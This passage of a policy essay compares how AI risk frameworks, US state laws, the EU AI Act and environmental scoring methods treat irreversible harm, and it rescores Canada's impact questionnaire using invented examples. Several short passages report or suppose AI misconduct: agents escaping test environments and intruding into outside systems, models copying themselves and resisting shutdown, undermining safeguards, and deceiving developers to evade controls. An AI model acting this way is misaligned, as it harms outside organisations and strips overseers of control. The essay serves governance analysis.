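| A new crop disease spreads slowly, and nobody can stop it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Online fraud grows for years, but banks can block it and refund the victims | No | No | No |
| A government gradually becomes unable to work without AI | No | Only at a late stage | Unclear |

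Grouping sudden harms with irremediable ones makes sense if the aim is to decide what needs preparation, because in both cases it is too late to start work on a response once the harm has begun. OpenAI's announcement *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the five criteria as making a capability a priority "to prepare in advance".

The last case in the table is harder because the answer depends on which outcome the assessor considers. In the final state, nobody can run the government by hand and there is no feasible remedy, but after three years the government can still rehire its officers. An assessor who considers only the early stages would leave the risk out, even though those are the stages when preparation would help.

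Three categories met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI explicitly applied the fifth criterion to self-improvement, which it separated from other kinds of model autonomy partly because the risk was "potentially irremediable". If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold in any of these categories, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

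OpenAI, by contrast, places nuclear and radiological weapons only in a "Research Category", without thresholds of their own, even though a nuclear explosion is about as immediate and irremediable as a harm can be. Its reasons are that building a weapon involves physical obstacles and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also left out models that can copy themselves and resist shutdown, because it considered its account of how they would cause severe harm too immature.

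Requiring measurability can exclude the permanent harms that people understand least, though the requirement is reasonable because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI still plans some responses for its Research Categories. For example, if it finds that a model can undermine safeguards, its case for releasing a highly capable model must hold up despite that ability.

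OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. It said that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria, without specifying which one they fail, and that many of them need society-wide solutions. The EU's code still requires developers to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI covers it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and EU law, where it calls its approach "exploratory".

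Under that document, OpenAI considers the "scale and probability of harm" when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Two risks of equal scale and probability could therefore get the same treatment even if only one would cause permanent harm. But the company handles uncertainty more cautiously than the Canadian form does, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

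### Deaths and dollars in California and New York

Under the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two results:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

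The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that amounts to a serious crime such as murder or theft.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version set the thresholds at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers halved the death threshold and kept the dollar threshold, which suggests that these numbers are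 conventions, like the cut-offs between Canada's impact levels.

Neither state's definition mentions duration or reversibility. If a model helps someone release a toxic gas that permanently blinds 50 people, the harm is below the threshold for injuries, but it would be above the threshold if the gas seriously injured 51 people who all recovered within a year. The definitions also have no higher category, so an attack that injures 51 people and one that kills everyone are both "catastrophic".

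The words "single incident" exclude most gradual losses. Citizens could slowly lose control over their government without any identifiable incident, death or loss of property. Kolt criticised Canada's draft AI law for recognising only certain harms to individuals. The same criticism applies to the Californian and New York laws, although their thresholds are much higher.

Both laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which can include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This loss is especially hard to reverse because the developer can't reliably get every copy back. However, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury or meets another part of the definition. Under the EU's code, developers report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days,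 whether or not anyone is hurt.

A good argument for thresholds like California's is that a court can count the dead and estimate the damage after an incident, but might have to wait years to learn whether a harm was permanent. Developers also know in advance what scale of disaster they have to plan for. However, a law can use such thresholds and still require developers to record whether the harm would be permanent. From 2027, California must review every year which models and developers count as "frontier" or "large", but the mandatory review doesn't cover what counts as catastrophic.

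### Irreversible disruption in the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, irreversibility can also determine whether a company has to report harm that has already happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains this duty for providers of high-risk systems. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
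- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Only the infrastructure part of the definition of a serious incident requires irreversibility. Providers must report an irreversible disruption of infrastructure within 2 days, one of the shortest deadlines, compared with 10 days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents.

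The Commission's draft interprets "irreversible" in a relative sense. A disruption can qualify if people have to rebuild physical infrastructure, if it destroys specialised equipment that isn't readily available, or if it contaminates water, soil or air. Other examples are damage to essential records that nobody can reliably restore, or to a power substation or rail junction that would take years to repair or replace. If the provider doesn't yet know whether the disruption is irreversible, it should send an initial report anyway. This handles doubt much better than Canada's rule for unknown answers, and it adds little burden because the provider can correct the report later.

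A long disruption may not count as irreversible if engineers can eventually repair it. Suppose an AI system that controls a city's water supply fails, and 200,000 homes have no running water for three weeks before engineers fully restore it. The failure would be serious, but probably not irreversible under the draft. If it also made people seriously ill, the provider would have to report it under the health part of the definition, which has a longer deadline. If it caused only hardship, the provider might not have to report it under this Article at all, although a test based on duration would cover it.

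The wording matches the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which the Commission quotes. But the OECD's lower category, "AI incident", includes reversible infrastructure disruptions, and the AI Act does not require these to be reported. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, partly fills this gap by requiring operators of essential services to report severe operational disruptions even if they are reversible.

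For property and the environment, the draft treats permanence as one factor among several. An assessor considers whether damaged property can be restored, how culturally significant it is and how important it is to people's livelihoods. For environmental damage, the factors include whether the damage is reversible and whether it is short-term, medium-term or long-lasting. This is more flexible than the infrastructure rule because a severe but repairable harm can still count.

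A permanent loss for one benefit claimant would often go unreported, because the draft limits reportable breaches of fundamental rights to those that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale. If a family loses its home after being wrongly refused a benefit, the provider may have nothing to report unless the refusal also caused one of the other reportable harms. The Commission wants to spare authorities reports that they don't need to act on. That is a fair concern, but one family's loss may be the first sign of a fault that affects thousands of people.

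### When models under test entered outside systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research activities. Lawyers were already contesting its reach in October (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

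The Commission's draft defines irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The draft doesn't cover general-purpose models, but the EU's code uses the same phrase for them, so we can test the definition on an intrusion by one. Suppose a model enters a company's network, and the company shuts it out, changes its passwords and restores its files from backups within two days. The incident wouldn't meet the definition, because the company has repaired the damage and the network may not be critical infrastructure.

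The answer could be the same even if part of the harm were permanent. If the model copied confidential files, nobody could make them secret again, but the company could still operate, so the intrusion wouldn't have caused an irreversible disruption. If the model had instead destroyed a hospital's only copy of its patient records, the disruption could qualify, because lost records are among the Commission's examples.

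A developer that follows the EU's code would still have to report a repairable intrusion within five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks. In California, an intrusion that hurt nobody and caused modest damage probably wouldn't be a critical safety incident. It might be one if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

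It seems right to keep repairable intrusions out of the infrastructure category, since calling them irreversible would make the word meaningless. But authorities should still hear about them quickly, because they show what a model can do and tends to do, and the next model might enter a power company's network. The Commission describes incident reporting as an early warning system. A report due only after irreversible damage comes too late for the people already harmed, though it can still protect others who use the same model.

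The code partly solves this through "near misses", situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers take them into account when identifying risks, and a near miss can be a reason to update a model's safety report. A repaired intrusion could be treated the same way, as evidence about an irreversible one that hasn't happened yet.

### Score, filter or description

The EU's code mainly uses irreversibility to describe risks, while OpenAI's framework and the infrastructure part of the AI Act's definition mainly use it to help decide which harms qualify. NVIDIA is one of the few developers to score permanence, but its formula can give frequency more weight, so a rare, permanent disaster can rank below a frequent, temporary one.

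A description avoids that kind of trade-off and lets a developer explain exactly what people couldn't restore. But as with the Council of Europe's method, the developer doesn't have to do anything differently as a result.

A filter affects decisions at only one point. A cyberattack that causes $300 billion in repairable damage and a loss of control that ends human civilization could both meet OpenAI's five criteria, and after that the framework has no separate grade for permanence. OpenAI could reply that it needs to prevent both, and that finer grades would add little when a model near either threshold already requires strong safeguards. This is persuasive if the company can fully address every tracked risk. If it has to choose which safeguard to build first, it needs to know which harm people could recover from.

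The timing of an irreversibility test also matters. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has to predict whether a harm would be irremediable, so it can miss a danger nobody has imagined. Under the AI Act's reporting rule, a provider judges a disruption that has already occurred, so its judgment is more reliable but there is less time to act on it.

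## Could one score register permanent harm to a person and to a civilization?

Environmental assessors have for decades rated the permanence and reversibility of harm from projects that might contaminate one well or ruin a whole coastline. If a formula already exists that can put small and large permanent harms on one scale, it probably comes from environmental assessment.

### Scoring polluted groundwater in two ways

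Pastakia and Jensen (1998), in *The Rapid Impact Assessment Matrix (RIAM) for EIA*, describe a method for rating each effect of a project on five criteria:

score = importance × magnitude × (permanence + reversibility + cumulative effect)

Importance runs from 0 to 4 and works roughly like scope. An effect that matters only at the site gets 1, and one that matters to national or international interests gets 4. Magnitude runs from −3 for major harm to +3 for major benefit. Each term in the bracket is 2 for the milder answer (temporary, reversible or not cumulative), 3 for the more serious one, and 1 if it doesn't apply. The worst possible score is −108. Pastakia and Jensen sort the results into bands, five of them negative, because they don't claim that a single score is precise.

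The scoring method multiplies importance by magnitude because plain sums "could provide identical results for different conditions". It adds the ratings for permanence, reversibility and cumulativeness to keep any one of them from changing the result alone, but one still can when the score is near the boundary between two categories. For example, an effect with importance 2 and magnitude −2 that is permanent and cumulative scores −32 if it is reversible and −36 if it is irreversible, which moves it from "moderately negative" to "significant negative".

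Pastakia and Jensen tested the method on a planned landfill for coal ash in Esbjerg, Denmark. Without a drainage system, pollutants would leach into the groundwater. The assessors rated this effect permanent, irreversible and cumulative, but slight (a magnitude of −1), so it scored 2 × −1 × 9 = −18, in the second-mildest negative band. Leaching into the sea had the same three ratings but a magnitude of −3, so it scored −54.

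The main alternative is a long sum, usually credited to the Spanish engineer Vicente Conesa Fernández-Vítora. EGAS's *Annex 7* (2019), from an assessment for Egypt's state natural gas company, credits the criteria to Buroz instead:

importance = 3 × intensity + 2 × extent + timing + persistence + reversibility + synergy + accumulation + directness + frequency + recoverability

In EGAS, intensity scores up to 12, extent and recoverability up to 8 each, and each of the other criteria up to 4, so the total runs from 13 to 88. Reversibility accounts for at most 4 points, but persistence and recoverability also concern lasting harm, and the three together can account for 16 points, or 18% of the maximum. Canada's two criteria apparently account for at most 8 of 169, or 5%. EGAS also scores a return to the original conditions, which can happen naturally, separately from what corrective measures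 can achieve, while Canada's form covers both in one question.

To compare the formulas, suppose an assessor using the sum rates the Danish groundwater 2 on intensity, extent and timing, 1 on synergy, and the highest possible on everything else.

| Case | Multiplied score, ignoring the sign | Summed score |
|---|---|---|
| The groundwater pollution as rated | 2 × 1 × 9 = 18 | 41 |
| The same pollution, but reversible and easy to clean up | 2 × 1 × 8 = 16 | 31 |
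| Irreversible pollution of the greatest magnitude and reach | 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 | 83 |

Removing irreversibility cuts the score by about a quarter in the sum, compared with a ninth under multiplication. Size makes more difference under multiplication, where the worst case scores six times as much as the groundwater, compared with about twice as much in the sum. Neither formula reflects both irreversibility and size well, and both cap the score. A country's lost fishery and the end of humanity could both score 108, and on EGAS's scales for persistence and reversibility, six years and forever both get 4.

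### Did these criteria change any decisions?

Environmental law also uses the criteria without a score. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to report any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources that a project would involve. Since a 2023 amendment, the duty covers only federal resources, so it is a poor model for recording what a person loses. Under the EU's directive on environmental impact assessment, authorities consider the reversibility, duration, probability, onset and frequency of impacts when deciding whether certain projects need a full assessment.

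There is little evidence that any of this changes what gets built. Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024), in *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*, write that after more than fifty years, supporters of environmental assessment still can't demonstrate that it is worth the time and expense. US reports average 700 pages, although the rules set a limit of 150, or 300 for unusually complex projects. Few decision-makers can absorb that much, and those who already favour a project tend to pick out the evidence that supports it. They describe their article as a thought piece, not a systematic review, and they consider assessment as a whole, so an "irreversible" rating might still have stopped particular projects.

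In *Developing the RIAM method (rapid impact assessment matrix)*, Jalava, Kuitunen and Ijäs (2010) compared the method's significance classes with unaided judgment, using projects that had applied for EU regional funding. Such a comparison can show whether the two are consistent, but not whether the score changes decisions. To learn that, a funder would have to decide some applications with the score and some without.

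### Cox's proof and the replies to it

Most assessors of technology use a grid of likelihood and severity instead of these formulas. Cox analyzed such grids mathematically in a 2008 paper and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. His most damaging result is that when more severe hazards are also rarer, a grid can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

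Suppose a grid has two rows and two columns, where frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 is "high". A hazard with one high rating is a medium risk, and a hazard with none is a low risk. If frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, a hazard with a frequency of 0.70 and a severity of 0.05 is a medium risk, while one with 0.40 and 0.35 is a low risk. Multiplying frequency by severity gives 0.035 for the first and 0.14 for the second, so the "low" risk is four times as large. The grid ranks every such pair in the wrong order, because the product is at least 0.125 in the low cell and always below that in the medium cells. It therefore does worse than a coin toss, which would rank a pair correctly half the time.

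Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern in many, if not most, uses of risk matrices, because risk managers have already made the worst hazards rare. Human extinction would be an extreme example.

They also tested how much the flaw matters in practice, using twelve infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, but the grid still ranked the real infections correctly, with larger calculated risks in the medium category than in the low one. The researchers got a wrong ranking only after adding invented infections to fill gaps in the data. However, risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. They concluded that people should keep using grids to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

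However, their calculated risks also depend on a judgment about severity. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and the TT virus, in the mildest category, a severity of 10. After multiplying by frequency, HIV scores 0.1 and the TT virus scores 3. That may be reasonable, since HIV was very rare among donors, but it assumes that 10,000 of the mildest infections are as bad as one case of HIV. Someone who thinks that no number of mild infections equals a permanent, deadly one would reject the calculation as well as the grid.

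Other defenders concede most of the criticism and point to convenience. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, finds grids effective for getting results quickly in a workshop, although inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends them to developers of advanced AI, partly because a grid lets a company put catastrophic risks beside its ordinary ones. This helps only if the company ranks them correctly, and Cox's result gives reason to doubt that it will.

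The four levels in Canada's questionnaire are broad enough to group very different systems together. Cox's point that nobody can rate severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain also applies fully to the questionnaire. The coin-toss result doesn't apply directly, because the questionnaire isn't a grid and doesn't multiply anything by likelihood.

### Two systems to rescore

Five changes might help the questionnaire register both kinds of permanent harm. We can test them on two invented systems, using the version with a 126-point maximum because published results reveal most of its weights.

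The benefit system in the earlier example automatically refuses subsistence payments. It has the most serious answer to every impact question and scores 73 points. Suppose it wrongly refuses 2,000 people a year, and 400 of them lose their homes before anyone corrects the mistake.

The infrastructure system controls a country's power grid with no human operator. A bad enough failure could destroy large transformers across the country, leaving 40 million people without electricity for the years it would take to build replacements. Nobody knows whether the society would recover. According to Government of Canada guidance, the directive wouldn't apply to this system because it doesn't make administrative decisions about clients, but suppose its owner fills in the form voluntarily.

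Staff choose a very high impact for health and for the economy, a high one for the environment, and little to none for rights and dignity. These answers add 13 points. Full automation and very high stakes add 4 points each, public scrutiny adds 3, and the use of several data sources and links to other computer systems adds a combined 8. Staff don't know whether the harm would be reversible or how long it would last, so they follow the rule for unknown answers and choose "Reversible" and "brief", which add 2. The total is 34 points, less than half the score of the benefit system. If the owner earned the 15% deduction for mitigation, the system would be at Level I even though it could black out the country.

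The table leaves out that deduction.

| Scoring rule | Benefit system | Power grid system |
|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 73 points, 58%, Level III | 34 points, 27%, Level II |
| Override for irreversible harm to 1,000 or more people | Level III, or Level IV if staff count three years of refusals | Level II |
| Impact points multiplied by scope | 39%, Level II | 33%, Level II |
| "Unknown" scored as irreversible and perpetual | 73 points, 58%, Level III | 40 points, 32%, Level II |
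| Override and new "unknown" rule together | Level III or IV | Level IV |
| Related systems assessed together | 73 points, 58%, Level III | 38 points, 30%, Level II |
| Separate safety review | Level III, no referral | Level II, plus a review before use |

### An override for wide, irreversible harm

Suppose a system is automatically rated Level IV if staff answer "Irreversible" and the harm could affect at least 1,000 people. If 400 people a year lose their homes, the total is below the threshold after one year but reaches 1,200 after three. The rule therefore needs to specify the period over which people are counted. Even then, a small programme that ruins 50 lives a year and closes after ten years would never meet the threshold, because its total is 500.

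The power grid system doesn't trigger the override, because the override depends on the staff's answer and they chose "Reversible" when they didn't know. The European Law Institute's model rules avoid this problem by listing systems that always need an assessment. A similar list of uses that always go to Level IV, such as control of a power grid, would work even if staff couldn't predict the harm, although someone would have to keep it up to date.

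An override, like the New South Wales default, keeps low scores elsewhere from offsetting a permanent loss. Bond and colleagues recommend a similar rule in environmental law, with limits on acceptable harm to air or water that apply before anyone weighs a project's benefits. They recommend it only for countries with a record of enforcing their laws.

The drawback is false alarms. Canada's register of federal AI systems lists 409. If 9 of them could cause wide, irreversible harm and staff wrongly flagged 5% of the other 400, the Treasury Board would receive 20 false alarms and at most 9 real cases. Each flagged system would need two expert reviewers and a human to make every final decision. After reviewing a dozen harmless permit tools, ministers might read the next file less closely.

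The override would also give officials a reason to understate how irreversible a harm is. They can look up the points for each answer in the public code, the Government of Canada's *aia-eia-js*. Changing "Irreversible" to "Difficult to reverse" now apparently lowers the score by only 1 point, but with an override it could save a department months of work and having to go to the Treasury Board. Little discourages this, as Bitar, Hall and Deshaies noted in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone over the directive.

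Even honest staff may avoid the top answer. A review of oil industry papers summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) lists "centering bias", the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, among the known flaws of risk matrices.

### Multiplying by scope

Following Pastakia and Jensen's method, staff could multiply the impact points by the number of people the system could harm. If they used the raw number, the power grid system's factor would be 20,000 times the benefit system's, and the score of every benefit system in the country would round to zero.

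A gentler factor is the number of digits in the number of people harmed, which is 4 for 2,000 people, 8 for 40 million, and 10 for all eight billion. The benefit system has 42 impact points and 31 others, so it scores 42 × 4 + 31 = 199. The power grid system has 19 impact points and 15 others, so it scores 19 × 8 + 15 = 167. The maximum score rises from 126 to 504 because the scale has to cover extinction.

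The benefit system's percentage score drops from 58% to 39% because the scale is now longer, which takes the system from Level III to Level II. The claimants lose the guarantee that a human will make the final decision, although nothing about their situation has changed. The power grid system's score rises only from 27% to 33%, which is still lower than the benefit system's.

A government could keep the old cut-offs in points, which would put both systems at Level IV. But then a parking permit tool used by two million people, with the mildest answer to seven impact questions, would go from 7 impact points to 49. The increase of 42 points is more than the width of a whole level, even though a mistake could at worst delay a permit.

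Multiplication works for ranking harms of the same kind. An agency with several benefit systems could use it to choose which to examine first. It is much less suitable for setting cut-offs that have to protect a single claimant when the same scale must also cover harm to everyone on Earth.

### Treating "unknown" as possibly irreversible

If an unknown answer counted as "Irreversible" or "perpetual", the power grid system would gain 6 points and stay at Level II. The benefit system's score wouldn't change, because its staff know how bad the harm is. Even if they hadn't known, the present rule would have given it 67 points, which is also Level III. The new rule would change either system's level only if combined with an override, and together they would raise the power grid system to Level IV.

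Brazil's original evidence rule and the idea of quasi-option value both support treating doubt this way, but the combination would also send many harmless new systems to ministers.

The change would affect small projects even without an override. If staff for the Employment Insurance model that closes old files had said they were unsure whether its effects were reversible, the 3 extra points would have moved the model to Level II and required a peer review. A team that had doubts but still answered "Reversible" would avoid the extra work.

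Extra points don't produce evidence, so it would be better to record "unknown" as a separate answer and require a plan for finding out. The benefits office could call 200 people whose refusals it later reversed and ask what they lost in the meantime. The power grid's owner can't do the same, but it could count the country's spare transformers and ask manufacturers how long new ones would take.

### Assessing a department's systems together

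US environmental law has a precedent for this. *Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA* requires an agency to address all related actions in the same analysis. If an airport extends a runway to take more passengers, the analysis also covers the larger terminal and the new roads. It also covers similar projects planned nearby by other organisations if they would add traffic.

Employment and Social Development Canada assessed its two Employment Insurance models separately, although both sort claims that may need recalculating. Adding their scores of 27 and 30 would give a total near the top of Level II, but that total wouldn't mean much. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* warns that two risks in the lowest category don't necessarily add up to one in the next, and that a rating depends on how detailed the description of the risk is. A department could therefore change a total just by describing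 one system as three.

It is more sensible to complete the form once for the group of systems, using the gravest answer to each question. The benefit system already has the gravest impact answers, so assessing it together with the department's fraud and debt collection tools leaves its score at 73. But staff would have to consider a claimant who is refused by one system, flagged by another and pursued for money by a third, and might find that the appeals office can't handle all three disputes before the claimant's rent is due.

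For the power grid, suppose the group includes the tools that detect faults and schedule repair crews. Staff discover that all three systems run on the same AI model, so the engineers meant to take over in an emergency would lose their tools on the same day. The staff change their answers to "Difficult to reverse" and effects that can last years, which adds 4 points. The impact level stays the same, but the owner now knows that its emergency plan won't work.

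That knowledge is far more useful than the 4 points, and it could also reveal the slow loss of experienced officers in the example of 400 automated systems. But the assessment would be bigger and slower. A harmless scheduling tool might have to wait months because it shares a file with a dangerous controller, and a joint report could grow as long as the environmental reports that nobody finishes. A page listing which systems share a model, and who could do the work without it, would provide most of the benefit.

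### Safety cases and a separate review

In January 2025, the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada) proposed stronger measures to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The group asked for mandatory safety cases, scenario planning, continuous monitoring and more human oversight of advanced AI in federal institutions, according to its summary of the submission, *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It wanted safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation.

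A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The power grid's owner might argue that the controller can't disconnect more than two transformers in an hour, and support this with the design of a physical switch and test results. In scenario planning, staff work through possible futures in advance, such as a week in which the controller fails during a storm. Officials don't have to assign points to either one.

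There is little sign that the government adopted the two most distinctive requests, safety cases and scenario planning. The Government of Canada's 2026 page for the questionnaire mentions neither, though it lists legal consultation, testing, monitoring of outcomes and recourse among the directive's requirements. Bitar and colleagues recorded that monitoring was already required before the submission, so it doesn't count as a success for the group. AIGS Canada reports in *Our Work* that the top recommendation of its white papers in 2023 and 2024 was adopted, but doesn't claim this for the submission on the directive.

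A government could still apply the idea to a few systems. It would add two questions to the form, on whether a failure could stop an essential service and whether the system controls physical equipment. A yes to either would send the system to a separate safety review, whatever its score. The benefit system would stay at Level III and wouldn't need the review. The power grid system would stay at Level II, but its owner couldn't switch it on until the reviewers accepted a safety case.

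Staff can answer this question from what they already know. For example, they know that their software controls a power grid, even if they can't say whether a society would recover from a long blackout. A false answer is also easier to catch than an optimistic guess about reversibility.

Some of the expertise already exists. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers human and organisational factors and the use of established engineering principles for safety. But nuclear engineers, who have decades of experience with plants, have much less with general-purpose AI models, whose failures are harder to list in advance.

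A separate review would be expensive, and reviews would probably compete for the same few experts. A broad question about physical equipment would also apply to a thermostat in a government office. Because the owner writes the safety case and chooses the evidence, an agreeable reviewer could let it become another long form. *Assembling Accountability* (2023) warns against relying on self-assessment and narrow technical metrics for algorithms, and a safety case can have both problems unless the reviewers run their own tests and can refuse approval.

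### Leaving the forms alone

The scope calculation is a good argument for not changing the score. Making the scale long enough to include extinction took protection away from benefit claimants. No choice of weights removes this conflict, because a single total has to rank the two harms against each other. Officials don't need that ranking, since different people provide human decisions on housing claims and physical switches on power grids, and both can go ahead.

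Separate instruments can also be revised independently. The Government of Canada already has one for AI agents, the *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which covers agents that carry out a task in a way nobody wanted and unintended interactions between systems. It tells departments to check whether the directive applies too. Adding these subjects to the questionnaire would have required new weights and totals and caused another break with older scores.

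The drawback of using a separate instrument is that a dangerous system can easily end up being assessed under neither. The power grid system is outside the directive, and a guide isn't binding the way a licence is. The Law Commission of Ontario's *National Sprint on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2025) called for a Canadian framework for governing AI that fits emerging international standards, but Canada's last attempt at an AI law failed.

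The benefit score needs a clear rule about whose harm to rate, and the questionnaire needs a referral question that adds no points. Neither change requires officials to estimate the chance of human extinction. The referral requires an office with the staff to receive it and the power to reject the system, and Canada's directive doesn't create one for a system like the power grid controller.
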